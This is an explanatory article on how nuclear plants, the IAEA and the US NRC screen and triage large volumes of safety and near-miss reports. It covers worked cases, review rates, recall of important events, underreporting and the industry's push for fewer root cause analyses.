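# How safety reports are triaged when only a small share is reviewed in depth

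## What screening is and what "reviewed" means

Screening is a quick first assessment to decide how much further attention a safety report gets. Nuclear plants, airlines, railways and hospitals ask their staff to report whatever went wrong or nearly did, and the busier reporting systems receive far more reports than anyone could investigate. Screeners therefore pass on only a few for full investigation, and the rest lead to a simple repair, a database entry, or no action.

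Organisations want reports of minor incidents because serious accidents are too rare to learn much from. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a handbook chapter with data up to 2002, cites a ratio that a researcher named Bird derived from 1.5 million reported incidents: for each accident with a serious injury, there were ten minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. If the harmless incidents have the same causes as the serious accident, staff can find and fix those causes before anyone gets hurt. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes safety standards for nuclear power, treats this premise as settled. Its *Low Level Event and Near Miss Process for Nuclear Power Plants* (2012) states that significant events usually have the same causes as minor ones, and lists accidents that had forerunners. For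 example, before a collision near London's Paddington station killed 31 people, trains had passed one signal there at danger eight times between 1993 and 1999.

The evidence that small events predict large ones is limited. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* cites preliminary data from the Dutch chemical industry in support and, against it, a study by Wright of confidential reports from Scottish railway staff. Wright found that technical faults made up 21% of the causes of near misses (occurrences that could have had bad consequences but by good fortune did not) but only 1% of the causes of unsafe acts, such as a driver departing from procedure. Organisational and managerial causes made up 30% for near misses and 54% for unsafe acts. Wright's table doesn't include accidents, so it cannot show that small events fail to predict large ones. It does suggest that what investigators learn depends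 on which small events they look at, which screening determines.

### The path of one report

One of the worked cases in the IAEA's *Best Practices in Identifying, Reporting and Screening Operating Experience* (2008) begins with a technician removing the motor from a feedwater valve whose stem had probably broken. The system was still under pressure, so the crew had fitted a device to hold the stem in place. The retaining nut needed more force than it should have, so the technician suspected a problem, stopped, and told the supervisor. Despite the device, the pressure was pushing the stem outwards as the nut came loose, and with more turning the stem could have shot out of the valve.

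The next step is a written report. For a near miss like this one, it can be very short, giving just what happened and the direct or apparent cause. The report then goes to a screening committee, which meets weekly at many plants and daily at some. The IAEA recommends a group with mixed expertise (operations, maintenance, radiation protection, human factors) so that no single person can dismiss something important. In the valve case, the committee finds that the event had low potential significance and that no similar event had happened before. It gives the report routine priority, decides against root cause analysis (the formal search for the underlying reasons an event happened), and assigns the report to trending only. Trending means coding many minor reports and looking for patterns across them.

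The IAEA prints two different versions of this case, one to illustrate noticing a problem and the other to illustrate screening. In the first, carrying on could have injured people. In the second, the crew had already taken measures to protect personnel, and the worst outcome was further damage to equipment. Trending seems a reasonable end for the second version but is harder to defend for the first, since under the same guidance near misses with potentially significant consequences may need in-depth root cause analysis. A committee working from a few lines of text can reach a different decision because of one sentence about precautions.

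Another of the IAEA's cases went from report to investigation to corrective action. A worker was wiping grease off a battery cell with a tissue soaked in white spirit when the cell exploded. Nobody was hurt, and the worker reported it immediately. Tests later showed that rubbing vigorously with such a tissue could generate a static charge of 12 kilovolts. The plant then added a precaution to its cleaning procedure that allowed only demineralised or soapy water, not spirit or other chemicals.

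That precaution is the corrective action, the change meant to stop the event from happening again. The IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* (2018) recommends that a named manager be responsible for each corrective action and that the plant track it to completion. People who report problems should also get acknowledgement and feedback. Both the battery worker and the valve technician should get an answer, even if it is only that the report went into a database and nobody plans to do more with it.

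### Read, selected, investigated

A safety manager who says the plant reviewed all of last year's reports could mean that someone read them, selected them for further analysis, or investigated them to root cause. Far fewer reports may reach the later stages, so a reader who knows only how many were read can badly misjudge how many were analyzed further. Suppose a plant receives 5,000 reports a year (the numbers here are invented, but the order of magnitude is realistic). Staff read and code all 5,000, and the committee selects 400 for further analysis. Of those, 350 get a short evaluation of the apparent cause and 50 get a full root cause analysis. The plant has read 100% of its reports, screened in 8%, and investigated 1% to root cause.

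Screening need not cover every event. The IAEA accepts three approaches: going through all events, taking a representative sample, or making an initial selection of those that may need detailed investigation.

In-depth review goes beyond reading and coding a report to look for the causes and possible consequences of the event. The review rate is the share of reports that get this analysis. The short apparent-cause evaluation barely counts as in-depth review. The invented plant therefore has a review rate of 8%, provided it finishes the reviews it has selected, and a root-cause share of 1%.

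Cost gives a rough check on what a word like "analysed" can mean in practice. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* quotes Leape's estimate that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from US pilots and air traffic controllers, spent about $3 million a year to analyse some 30,000 reports, or $100 each. That pays for an expert to read and code a report and perhaps phone the person who sent it, but not for an investigation. Leape remarked that thorough investigation of an accident would almost certainly cost far more.

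A report that the committee has screened out may still contribute to a pattern that is examined later. If trending reveals a significant adverse pattern, the IAEA wants a root cause analysis of it. How often this works depends heavily on how reports are coded. If there are too many codes for the number of reports, patterns take a long time to appear. If there are too few, the IAEA warns, different kinds of events are grouped together and meaningful trends become hard to analyse.

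### Why low review rates are partly deliberate

A review rate of a few per cent is in large part a policy choice. The IAEA wrote in 2008 that "not all events need a full root cause analysis". It said the nuclear industry was lowering the threshold for what staff should record "from incidents to anomalies with minor or no impact to safety", in order to catch early signs of trouble, and it told managers to expect thousands of inputs. It also said that choosing reporting and screening thresholds meant balancing the search for improvement, the timeliness of the process and the resources available, and that managers should revisit this balance periodically.

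Report volumes did grow, and by 2012 the IAEA put the best-performing plants at several thousand recorded events per reactor per year. At one Indian station with two reactors, reports rose from a few hundred a year to a few thousand after a web form replaced paper. Presumably the danger had not grown tenfold, and nothing suggests that the number of investigators had. A team that can complete 50 investigations a year will investigate 10% of reports when 500 come in and 1% when 5,000 do. A review rate can therefore fall because staff are reporting more freely, as managers wanted.

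There is also an argument against trying to review every report in depth. Most low-level events (undesirable occurrences with minimal consequences) need only a simple correction or an entry for trending. The IAEA cautions that plants that try to assign a corrective action to every one can end up with an "overwhelming and debilitating" number of corrective actions. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* similarly warns that trivial mishaps can overwhelm managers, and adds that the money spent on a reporting system might have paid for safety improvements directly.

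All this justifies a low rate of in-depth review only if the screen picks the right reports and trending catches what the screen passes over. Programmes often fall short of this. Between 2006 and 2010, 70% of the IAEA's operational safety review missions to nuclear plants found weaknesses in how the plant reported and analysed low-level events and near misses, even though these plants had formal programmes and published guidance to follow. The figure does not separate poor reporting from poor analysis, and a "weakness" in a peer review can be quite small.

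### Four outcomes, and recall

A screen either selects a report for in-depth review or sets it aside, and the report either matters for safety or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports and reviews 50 of them in depth. Twenty of the 50 turn out to be important, but another 30 important reports are unexamined among the 950 that the screen set aside.

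| | Important | Not important | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 20 (rightly selected) | 30 (needlessly selected) | 50 |
| Screened out | 30 (missed) | 920 (rightly set aside) | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of all the important reports that the screen selected:

recall = rightly selected ÷ (rightly selected + missed) = 20 ÷ (20 + 30) = 40%

The screen missed 60% of the important reports, even though the same table shows that it classified 940 of the 1,000 reports (94%) correctly. It also did far better than chance, finding 20 important reports when 50 reports drawn at random would contain two or three on average. A shortage of investigators didn't cause the misses in this example, because there were 50 places and 50 important reports, so a perfect screen would have caught every one.

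The programme's investigators can see only the top row. They know that 20 of their 50 cases were worth the effort. (This is also 40%, but it measures how well they spent their time, not recall.) They can't tell the 30 missed reports from the other 920 that were screened out, because that would take an in-depth review and nobody carried one out. For example, the committee may have been right to send the valve-stem near miss to trending, or the retaining device may have had a design fault that an investigation would have uncovered. The file would look the same in both cases. To estimate recall, someone has to go back and examine some of the screened-out reports.

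A committee can also correct its earlier decisions. The IAEA notes that screening happens at several points as a report develops and that later findings may change an event's classification. Corrections are more likely for reports already under investigation than for those in the database, where nobody is looking for new findings.

### Loss before reporting and loss after it

Recall covers only filed reports. If another 50 important events in the example went unreported, the programme would have caught 20 out of 100, but its recall would still be 40%.

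The IAEA sorts the reasons events go unreported into fear, a belief that reporting is useless, acceptance of risk, and practical obstacles. People worry about punishment or embarrassment, find the form too cumbersome, or fix the problem themselves and see no point in reporting it. This last habit is a particular problem with small human errors, because the person who made the error often corrects it on the spot, leaving no trace outside their own memory.

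Denmark provides a rare measurement of this loss. In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association said on national television that controllers were not reporting cases in which aircraft came too close together, because they feared retribution and disclosure. According to *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a parliamentary committee took up the matter and the government proposed a law for confidential, non-punitive reporting. Two years after the change, reports of such near misses had risen from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, according to figures that the IAEA reproduces from Denmark's air traffic service. If near misses were about as common as before, controllers had been leaving at least 60% of them unreported, and presumably more, since some would have gone unreported under the new law too.

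The loss is also uneven. In 2000 airline crews sent NASA's system 26,623 reports, while pilots in general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) sent 8,501, although general aviation logged many more flying hours. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* attributes the gap partly to the protection against penalties that filing a report gives, which matters more to airline pilots because their livelihood depends on their licence. Airline pilots also fly with a co-pilot who might report the event if they do not. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on interviews and on comparing rates. If it holds, the reports that reach screening already over-represent the people with the most to gain from filing, and careful screening cannot correct that.

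A report can also be lost after it is filed, if nobody examines it closely enough to see that it matters. This is a separate failure from underreporting, and it can discourage future reports. The IAEA lists the impression that reports fall into a "black hole" among the reasons staff give for not reporting, and staff get that impression when their reports are screened out and they never hear back. Encouraging reports can in turn increase losses at screening. A simpler form and a promise not to punish will bring in events that used to go unreported, but the same committee has to screen them all, so it must set aside a larger share than before.

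## How a nuclear plant sorts its own reports

Several people at the plant judge a report before a screening committee discusses it. On the sample form for new problems in the IAEA's 2008 guide to reporting and screening, the worker who found the problem describes it. The worker's supervisor confirms that it is real and marks whether it needs further investigation, giving a reason if it does not. If anyone suspects that equipment is unreliable or out of action, or that the plant may have to notify the regulator, the shift supervisor or operations manager adds an assessment. The coordinator of the plant's operating experience programme (its system for learning from events) then proposes a category and one of four treatments: full root cause analysis, simplified root cause analysis, confirmation of the direct cause, or trending.

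Each department also has someone who goes through its reports before the meeting, gives each one a preliminary rating and suggests how deeply to investigate it. The reports go into a package the day before, and the committee approves or changes what the departments proposed.

These proposals probably settle most cases, because the committee has so little time for each report. At the invented plant with 5,000 reports a year, a committee that met every working day would see about 20 reports in each meeting, or three minutes per report if the meeting lasted an hour. A committee that met weekly would see about 96, and even a two-hour meeting would allow only 75 seconds for each. That is enough time to notice a rating that looks odd, but not to reconstruct what happened.

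A senior representative of the plant chairs the committee, which can hold an urgent meeting when an important event cannot wait. In 2008 the IAEA accepted individuals with broad knowledge of the plant as an alternative to a mixed group. Its stricter 2018 safety guide recommends a multidisciplinary team with the authority to assign the investigations it decides on.

### Significance, priority and history

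The committee judges how significant an event is by working through four groups of questions in the 2008 guide. It first asks whether the event affected nuclear safety, the barriers that contain radioactive material, fire protection or security, and whether the same fault could disable several components at once. It then asks which requirements the plant failed to meet, from regulations down to its own procedures. Next, it considers what the event involved, such as an injury, a skipped procedure, poor housekeeping or a gap in training. Last, it asks whether the event had consequences, was a near miss, or had happened before.

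Nearly every report will get a yes to at least one question. A drawing that doesn't match the pipework counts as a document inconsistency, and a hose left in a corridor counts as housekeeping. The committee can use the questions as a reminder of what to consider, but not to rank reports. The IAEA also prints an alternative list of 19 factors, most of which cover what an event could have done as well as what it did. Neither list comes with a scoring rule, so the committee has to rank reports by its own judgement.

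Priority is a separate decision about how quickly the plant must act. Some plants give high priority to anything that affects nuclear safety, personnel safety or plant reliability, moderate priority to anything that may affect only the plant's availability, and routine priority to the rest. Plants usually base priority on risk, meaning the probability that a similar event will happen at the plant multiplied by its consequences. An urgent problem doesn't always need a deep investigation. For example, a failed pump may need replacing today but little investigation, because everyone already knows why it failed.

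The committee also checks whether it has seen a similar event before. If it has, the IAEA wants the investigation to cover why the earlier corrective actions didn't work. It warns committees against closing a report merely because they have already screened a similar one. The warning is sensible because a familiar problem is easy to dismiss, even though its return is evidence that the last fix failed.

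### Five categories and three depths of analysis

The main example in the 2008 guide sorts events into five categories. The highest is high-level events, such as the rupture of a steam generator tube, which the plant must report to the regulator. The second is significant events that the plant reports to the rest of the industry, under criteria agreed with industry associations, and the third is significant events that it shares only with its utility's other plants. The last two are low-level events and near misses, reports of which normally stay inside the plant. The IAEA suggests that a plant decide whether to tell other plants about an event by asking whether it would have wanted to hear about it if it had happened elsewhere.

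An event's category largely determines how deeply the plant analyzes it. Events reportable to the regulator or the industry get a full investigation, and those shared within the utility get a simplified one that looks for apparent causes and main contributors. The plant tracks low-level events and near misses for trends.

A root cause analysis takes much more effort than trending. For a root cause analysis, the IAEA recommends a team with at least one member who has formal training and recent experience in the method. The team has to establish the full sequence of events, the technical, human and organisational causes, and what could have happened. It also has to find out whether the same condition or cause exists elsewhere in the plant. For trending, one experienced person can assign codes to a report from its description and apparent cause.

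Plants draw the lines between categories in different places. The 2008 guide reproduces four schemes, and this is a shortened version of the most concrete one:

| Category | Examples | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious injury or overexposure of a worker; uncontrolled radioactive release | Root cause |
| 2 | Reactor shutdown; effect on a safety system; major risk of serious injury | Root cause |
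| 3 | Failure of a non-safety control system; low risk of serious injury | Apparent cause |
| 4 | Minor condition with a clear direct cause and little or no consequence | Trending only |

Staff have 60 days to complete the analysis for the top three categories. The scheme also lists reasons to move an event up one category, but none to move an event down. The reasons to move one up include a recurring problem that earlier corrective actions failed to stop, other unresolved faults on the same safety equipment, and possible lessons about safety culture or human performance.

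Under another of the four schemes, an event that causes "some reduction" in the safety margin gets a root cause analysis only if the committee chooses. A third scheme requires one for events involving monetary losses or documents that bear official company seals. Two plants with identical events could therefore report very different shares of root cause analyses, and the plant with the larger share might be doing some of them on paperwork problems. Readers need to know which scheme a plant uses before they can infer much about safety from a high review rate.

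At some plants, staff begin with a flow chart of yes-or-no questions to decide whether a condition report describes a "condition adverse to quality", a term that also appears in US regulation. They then assign each adverse condition to one of three levels. The top level requires management attention, a root cause analysis and a check on whether the fix worked. The middle level requires staff to identify only the most probable cause, and the bottom level requires the apparent cause and trending. Staff treat all other reports as opportunities for improvement, which managers weigh by cost and benefit.

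### What changed in the 2018 guide

The IAEA's 2018 safety guide recommends that each plant write its own screening criteria, and sets three broad levels. Events with severe actual or potential consequences need a formal root cause analysis, and so do events with significant consequences that are likely to happen again. For events with moderate consequences, staff should find and correct the apparent causes. Adverse trends need a review even when they consist entirely of minor issues.

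The 2008 guide mentions potential consequences mostly in notes and exceptions, while the newer guide uses "actual or potential consequences" as the basic measure of every report's significance. Screeners are now expected to set a level of analysis for all reported issues, whereas plants could previously screen a representative sample. Screeners are also expected to consider what an issue might mean for parts of the plant other than the one that reported it.

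The 2018 guide's diagram of a typical programme does not fully reflect the change in its text. The diagram gives low-level events and near misses as the examples of issues "without significant safety implications", and an arrow leads from them to trending. A committee that followed the diagram would send near misses to trending by default, much as in 2008.

### The valve on the wrong unit

A worked example in the 2008 guide shows how a near miss can be taken out of trending because of its potential consequences. One reactor unit was running at full power and the unit next to it was ready to start up. An operator went to test a steam valve on one of the second unit's feedwater heaters (which warm the water on its way to the steam generators or reactor). The controllers for both units' valves were on the same platform, and he closed the running unit's valve instead. He realised his mistake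 immediately and reopened the valve within seconds. The water level in the running unit's heater fell, but not far enough to shut down the reactor, and later returned to normal.

The committee classified the report as a significant near miss because the mistake could have caused an automatic reactor shutdown. Nothing broke and the plant lost no output, so the report would have been among the lowest priorities if judged only by actual consequences. The committee gave it high priority, ordered a full investigation with root cause analysis, and decided to tell other plants but not the regulator.

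The decision seems right, because the plant could not count on the operator's quick correction, and the controllers would still be arranged the same way for the next operator. The decision is harder to reconcile with the valve-stem case, which the same guide assigns to trending even though the stem could have shot out of a pressurised valve. An automatic shutdown is a protective action that interrupts electricity generation and puts some strain on equipment, but a flying valve stem is not obviously milder, even with precautions in place for the crew.

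One possible explanation is that committees readily recognise a reactor shutdown as something to avoid because it is familiar and listed in the category tables, whereas they have to imagine a stem ejection from the details of the job. The IAEA defines a near miss partly by what would have happened if conditions had been "slightly different", but does not define "slightly". Committees therefore have to decide how far to follow a chain of hypothetical events, and they will tend to stop sooner when the report is short or the outcome unfamiliar.

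### The flange bolts

In another of the guide's cases, pressure suddenly dropped in a system that produces demineralised water. Several bolts had broken on a flange (the rim where two pipe sections join), and water was leaking. The procedure called for a torque wrench, which limits how hard a worker can tighten a bolt, but a quick look suggested that overtightening during earlier maintenance had weakened the bolts. The committee judged the event to be of low significance and found no similar earlier event. It gave the report routine priority and sent it to trending.

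Some weeks later, bolts failed on a flange of the auxiliary steam boiler and steam leaked out. This time someone asked a worker why he hadn't used a calibrated torque wrench. He said there often wasn't one available. The committee then asked for a deeper investigation.

The committee's first decision was defensible given what it knew. A leak of purified water is minor, and overtightening seemed to explain it fully. But the missing wrenches could affect any bolted joint the same maintenance staff worked on, perhaps including joints on safety equipment. The guide does not mention anyone asking about the wrench after the first leak. Asking might have uncovered the problem weeks earlier, without a root cause analysis.

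It's also doubtful that trending led to the discovery. The IAEA recommends coding every event at least by the equipment affected, the causes, and the actual or potential consequences, and sending trend reports to managers monthly or quarterly. The two leaks involved different equipment and different fluids. Only the cause could link them, and only if both coders recorded overtightening rather than, say, "bolt failure" for one and "maintenance error" for the other. Even then, two events would make a very weak trend. A second leak soon after the first, and a conversation with a worker about it, exposed the shortage. If the second leak had come two years later, with different people on the committee, it might well have gone to trending too.

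### Where the sorting goes wrong

The most basic weakness is that descriptions are short, so the committee has to judge potential consequences from a few lines. Some information never reaches the committee. At one station described in the IAEA's 2008 guide, supervisors toured the plant weekly and noted poor working practices on observation forms. They corrected the workers on the spot, then often left the problem out of the fields that fed the operating experience database. The station reported as many adverse conditions as comparable plants worldwide, so the gap would not have shown up in its totals.

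Department ratings are another weak point, though the evidence is mostly indirect. The department that owns a problem usually understands it best, but it may also have to staff any investigation and accept the criticism that follows, which gives it a reason to rate its own problems low. The IAEA describes department pre-screening as normal practice and does not fault it, but it does fault a plant where operations and maintenance managers decided for themselves, with no overall policy, whether turbine trips and near misses were worth reporting. Its self-assessment questions also include whether important problems are ending up in the programme for low-level events and near misses.

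The committee is supposed to correct for this. In 2018 the IAEA recommended that the team investigating a significant event be independent enough of line management to address organisational problems objectively. Its paragraphs on screening don't recommend the same for the people who propose ratings, although a low rating can prevent an independent investigation.

A committee can correct a department only if the right people attend. At one plant in the 2008 guide, 13 departments each had a representative on the operating experience committee, which oversaw the whole programme and not just screening. Attendance was 69% in January, 62% in February and 54% in March. Over the quarter, two representatives attended no meetings, four attended one, and six attended all of them. If the committee met once a month, nine representatives attended in January, eight in February and seven in March. Six of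 them were the same people each time, so only one of the other seven departments sent anyone in March. The IAEA noted that the representatives did this work part-time and that their commitment varied greatly from group to group.

The last weakness is in how plants handle reports after the committee sends them to trending. Review missions have often found plants running many separate processes for minor issues. One site in the 2008 guide collected plenty of low-level data but kept it in several departments' systems, alongside a site-wide system of reporting cards. The IAEA recommended better methods for analysing the data and mentioned that other plants had found a common database useful. Another station had a shared coding process, but each department added its own codes. Operations had separate codes for problems such as communication, self-checking and failure to follow procedures, while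 maintenance had a single code for all human performance. At a plant like that, a bolt overtightened for lack of a wrench would get the same code as any other mistake by a maintenance worker.

### Volumes and the push for fewer analyses

It is hard to establish how many of a plant's several thousand events a year get a root cause analysis. The IAEA suggests that each plant track the share of events it classifies at each level, as one of several indicators of how well its programme works, but it gives no typical values. The lack of figures matters in the US debate over whether plants analyse too much, because the two sides can describe the burden and the risk without a common figure for either.

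The US nuclear industry argues that plants were putting too many trivial matters through a demanding process. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked plants in the bulletin *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program* to reserve the formal corrective action programme for the most significant issues and to handle the rest through other approved processes, with fewer administrative requirements and more room for managers' judgement. Plants were to make the change by December 2016. A later bulletin, *Improving the Effectiveness of Issue Resolution to Enhance Safety and Reliability*, promoted common tools for the same purpose.

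In *Root Cause Analysis Tip*, Paradies (2016) agreed that the programmes had grown absurd. At some plants, he wrote, arriving late for training led to a condition report. But he wanted plants to do more root cause analyses, using a simpler method, and to stop wasting time on apparent-cause analyses of problems that only need coding. His company sells root cause analysis training, including a course on a simpler method, so he had a commercial interest in this proposal. Still, the proposal shows that a plant can reduce its workload without reducing the number of events it analyses to root cause.

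A case in the IAEA's guide independently supports the complaint about workload. Staff at one plant said that screening and evaluating incoming information was an excessive burden, and the recommended remedy was a central screening system at the utility's head office. That information came from outside the plant, though, so the case is weaker evidence about how many internal problems deserve analysis.

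The Nuclear Energy Institute went further in a draft technical report of May 2017. US regulations require a plant to determine the cause of any "significant condition adverse to quality" and prevent it from happening again. Under the draft, such a condition would get a full root cause analysis only if it carried high risk and its cause was ambiguous or complex. Other significant conditions would need only a lesser investigation. In a letter on the draft, the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wrote that its staff understood the aim to be more standardised and efficient programmes and a workforce better able to find and fix problems.

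The regulator set out its concerns that December in *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Observations* (2017). If a plant analysed a significant condition in too little depth, it might fail to correct the cause and so break the rules. The draft also allowed plants to limit only the consequences of a repeat where they couldn't practicably eliminate the condition, but the regulation requires them to prevent the repeat. If plants moved adverse conditions out of the central programme into other processes, they and the NRC could find it harder to notice adverse trends or the combined effect of a repair backlog.

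The concern about trends fits what the IAEA's reviewers found at plants with scattered data. Although the bolts were not nearly significant enough to fall under the draft's rule, they show how the other proposal, to analyse less when the cause seems clear, can fail. The cause of the first leak seemed clear, but the explanation was incomplete. A committee often can't know that a cause is clear until someone has looked for a deeper one.

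More formal analysis would not necessarily fix the problem. The US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General (2016) audited the corrective action programme at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is a nuclear weapons laboratory, not a power plant. The laboratory had dealt unsatisfactorily with 73% of 196 issues it had rated highly significant, and had closed about 46% of them without addressing the underlying cause. It had also closed about 70% of the lower-significance issues the auditors evaluated even though its actions missed the specific problem, were unfinished, or had never begun. These results could support the industry's plan, if they came from an overloaded programme, or count against it, if they show that the laboratory should not be trusted to decide which causes are clear. The audit can't settle this because it doesn't separate the effects of too much work from those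 of poor work.

The Nuclear Energy Institute had not asked for approval of its draft, and the NRC neither endorsed nor rejected it. The NRC left the plants responsible for complying with the regulations and said it would keep overseeing their programmes through inspections. Under the procedure for those inspections (NRC, 2023), inspectors assess how effectively a plant identifies, prioritises, evaluates and corrects its problems.

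## How regulators and industry bodies select from many plants' reports

A regulator sorts reports that the plants have already sorted. US plants must send the NRC a short notification soon after certain events, and a fuller licensee event report (LER) within 60 days. The LER gives the plant's findings on root causes and corrective actions, so the NRC's screeners usually know much more about an event than the plant's committee did when it first met. *Events Assessment*, a public NRC page, describes the great majority of event reports as routine. The screeners look for events that came close to a serious accident, and for weaknesses that other plants may share.

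### Level 1 and Level 2

The NRC describes its main screen in *NRR Reactor Operating Experience Program* (2019), an office instruction that staff call LIC-401. A team called the Clearinghouse, with members from several NRC offices, collects the plants' notifications and LERs, notices of defective parts, inspection findings, foreign reports, documents from the industry's own institute, and issues raised in daily calls with the regional offices. NRC staff can also raise concerns, and the team may consider accidents in aviation or the chemical industry with lessons for reactors.

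The Clearinghouse assigns each item one of two levels. Level 1 is for items that seem neither significant for safety nor likely to apply to other plants. Staff email a summary of these to colleagues who work on the subject, and usually do nothing more. Level 2 is for items that may be significant or may apply elsewhere. In theory, these normally lead to an "Issue for Resolution", in which an issue manager evaluates the event in depth and writes a memorandum to the branch chief, who decides whether to warn the industry, demand action from plants or change an NRC programme.

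Before deciding on Level 2, the team is supposed to consider several numerical criteria:

| Measure | Level 2 threshold |
|---|---|
| Conditional core damage probability, or increase in core damage probability | At least 1 in a million |
| Increase in the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material | At least 1 in 10 million per year |
| Inspection finding, on a scale of Green, White, Yellow and Red | White or higher |
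| Violation of NRC rules, on a scale where I is the most severe | Severity level III or higher |
| International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7 | 1 or higher |

There are also 16 qualitative guidelines. Some describe serious events, such as a release above the regulatory limits. Others cover events that may have done no harm: a new failure mode, a possible adverse trend, or a latent defect (a fault that stays hidden until someone needs the equipment). A specialist can also ask for Level 2.

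The qualitative guidelines are necessary because a risk model contains only the failures its modellers thought to include. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that plants' risk models had not captured 30% of the non-negligible accident precursors in the US between 2000 and 2010. A screen based on calculated risk alone would be weakest on the events the modellers had not anticipated.

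If Clearinghouse members disagree, the team leader polls them. LIC-401 doesn't specify what majority Level 2 requires or what happens to the view of a lone specialist who is outvoted, although that specialist could presumably still request Level 2 under the guidelines.

The team assigns Level 1 to incomplete reports, with the note "continue to follow". If a plant is still working on its root cause analysis, for example, the team is supposed to screen the event again when the analysis arrives. The team may also assign Level 1 to an important event because another NRC programme is already dealing with it. The number of Level 1 items is therefore a poor measure of how many events the NRC considered unimportant.

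The only performance measure in LIC-401 is speed. The Clearinghouse should screen and distribute more than 90% of incoming operating experience within 10 days, and all of it within 30. Speed matters because another plant may have the same defect. But a team could meet this target by assigning Level 1 to everything, and could still meet it if it rejected half of the important events. LIC-401 sets no target for the second look at items marked "continue to follow", which are among the easiest to lose track of.

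### How far practice follows the instruction

NRC staff do not fully follow the written procedure, LIC-401. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* (2025), they had not used the Issue for Resolution process since 2018. The NRC nevertheless kept that process in the 2019 revision. Staff worked partly from informal instruction sheets, including one on Level 2 screening, and partly from what colleagues told them. The auditors recommended rewriting LIC-401 to describe how staff now assess significance.

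The audit used emergency diesel generators as its test case and concluded that the NRC uses operating experience effectively when inspecting them, so outdated instructions had not obviously led to bad inspections. The auditors were more critical of the technical review groups, which are supposed to look for patterns across reports in their own subject and can catch what the Clearinghouse passes over. The two groups for diesel generators had 14 listed members. One had left the agency in 2022, nine did not know they were members, and another had not worked in the listed office for about eight years and had never evaluated any diesel reports. The remaining three knew they were members, and one of them was newly assigned.

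LIC-401 makes a branch chief responsible for periodic reviews of the programme's effectiveness. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the NRC carried them out every two years from 2006 to 2012, then stopped for lack of resources. Staff held quarterly retreats to discuss improvements instead. Those discussions are unlikely to reveal how many important events the team gave Level 1.

In August 2025, the 2019 revision was still the latest. Its certification date, apparently the deadline for a routine review, had passed in October 2024. The NRC did complete a five-year review of a related instruction on defect reports, *Procedures for Handling Deficiency Reports (10 CFR Part 21, 10 CFR 50.55(e))* (2025), and removed references to LIC-401 that it considered unnecessary.

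Changes to inspections could affect the screen more. In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), NRC staff asked the commissioners to approve changes to the inspection and assessment programme to improve efficiency. The NRC has said the proposals partly respond to an executive order directing it to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". Because a White finding is one of the criteria for Level 2, fewer White findings would mean fewer events reaching Level 2, even if LIC-401 stayed the same.

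### Measuring how close an event came

The conditional core damage probability (CCDP) is the probability of damage to the reactor core, given that the event happened. Analysts treat the event and any equipment failures that occurred as certain, then use a model of the plant to calculate how likely it was that enough of the remaining equipment and human actions would fail too.

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. (The plant and its numbers are invented, and much simpler than a real model.) The core suffers damage only if two diesel generators both fail, with a probability of 1 in 100 each, a steam-driven pump also fails (1 in 20), and the crew cannot restore power in time (1 in 10). If these failures are independent:

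CCDP = 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1 in 2 million

Now suppose that one generator was in pieces for maintenance when the storm arrived. Its probability of failing is 1, so:

CCDP = 1 × 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1 in 20,000

In both cases the other generator starts and nothing else goes wrong, but the probability of core damage was a hundred times higher in the second event. Real models cover far more sequences of failures and allow for a single cause that disables both generators at once.

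Often equipment is broken but nothing happens that would require it. Analysts then calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while the equipment was out of action. The increase depends heavily on how long that was. At the Pilgrim plant in 2019, a steam-driven cooling system was unavailable for about 50 days, which raised the probability by 3 in a million. At Peach Bottom the same year, a breaker fault disabled a diesel generator and one loop of an emergency cooling system while the other loop was out for planned maintenance. This lasted only 18 minutes, and the increase was about 1 in 100 billion.

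The analysts count at most one year of exposure, although some defects last much longer. Of the 74 precursors from degraded equipment that the NRC identified between 2010 and 2019, 18 involved conditions that had existed for at least a decade, and seven of those dated from the plant's construction. This is a good reason for the Clearinghouse's guidelines to include latent defects.

### From 218 reports to two precursors

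The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme uses these two measures to find the events that came closest to core damage. According to the NRC's page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, reviewers first compare every LER with a set of qualitative criteria. Those that pass are potential precursors, and analysts then estimate their risk. If inspectors have already assessed the risk from degraded equipment, the analysts normally accept that result. Otherwise they do their own analysis with a model of the plant.

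Plants submitted 218 licensee event reports (LERs) in 2019. According to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2019 Annual Report* (2020), reviewers screened out 183 of them (84%) and passed 35 to the analysts, though the report also gives this figure as 34. Only two were precursors. One involved the cooling system at Pilgrim, and the other was an automatic shutdown at Browns Ferry after a disturbance to its electrical output. The first screen had wrongly rejected the Browns Ferry LER, but the programme's own checks recovered it.

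The analysts cleared most of the others quickly. They rejected 27 with simplified or bounding calculations, in which an analyst makes pessimistic assumptions and stops if the risk is still below the threshold. At Limerick, for example, staff found a broken pipe connection on a diesel generator's lubricating oil system. The generator had run successfully about a month earlier, but the analyst assumed it would have failed if needed at any time in the previous 127 days. Even so, the increase in core damage probability was only 3 in 10 million. The analysts accepted inspection results for four more events and rejected one other after a detailed analysis. With the two precursors, this makes three detailed analyses out of 218 reports, or 1.4%.

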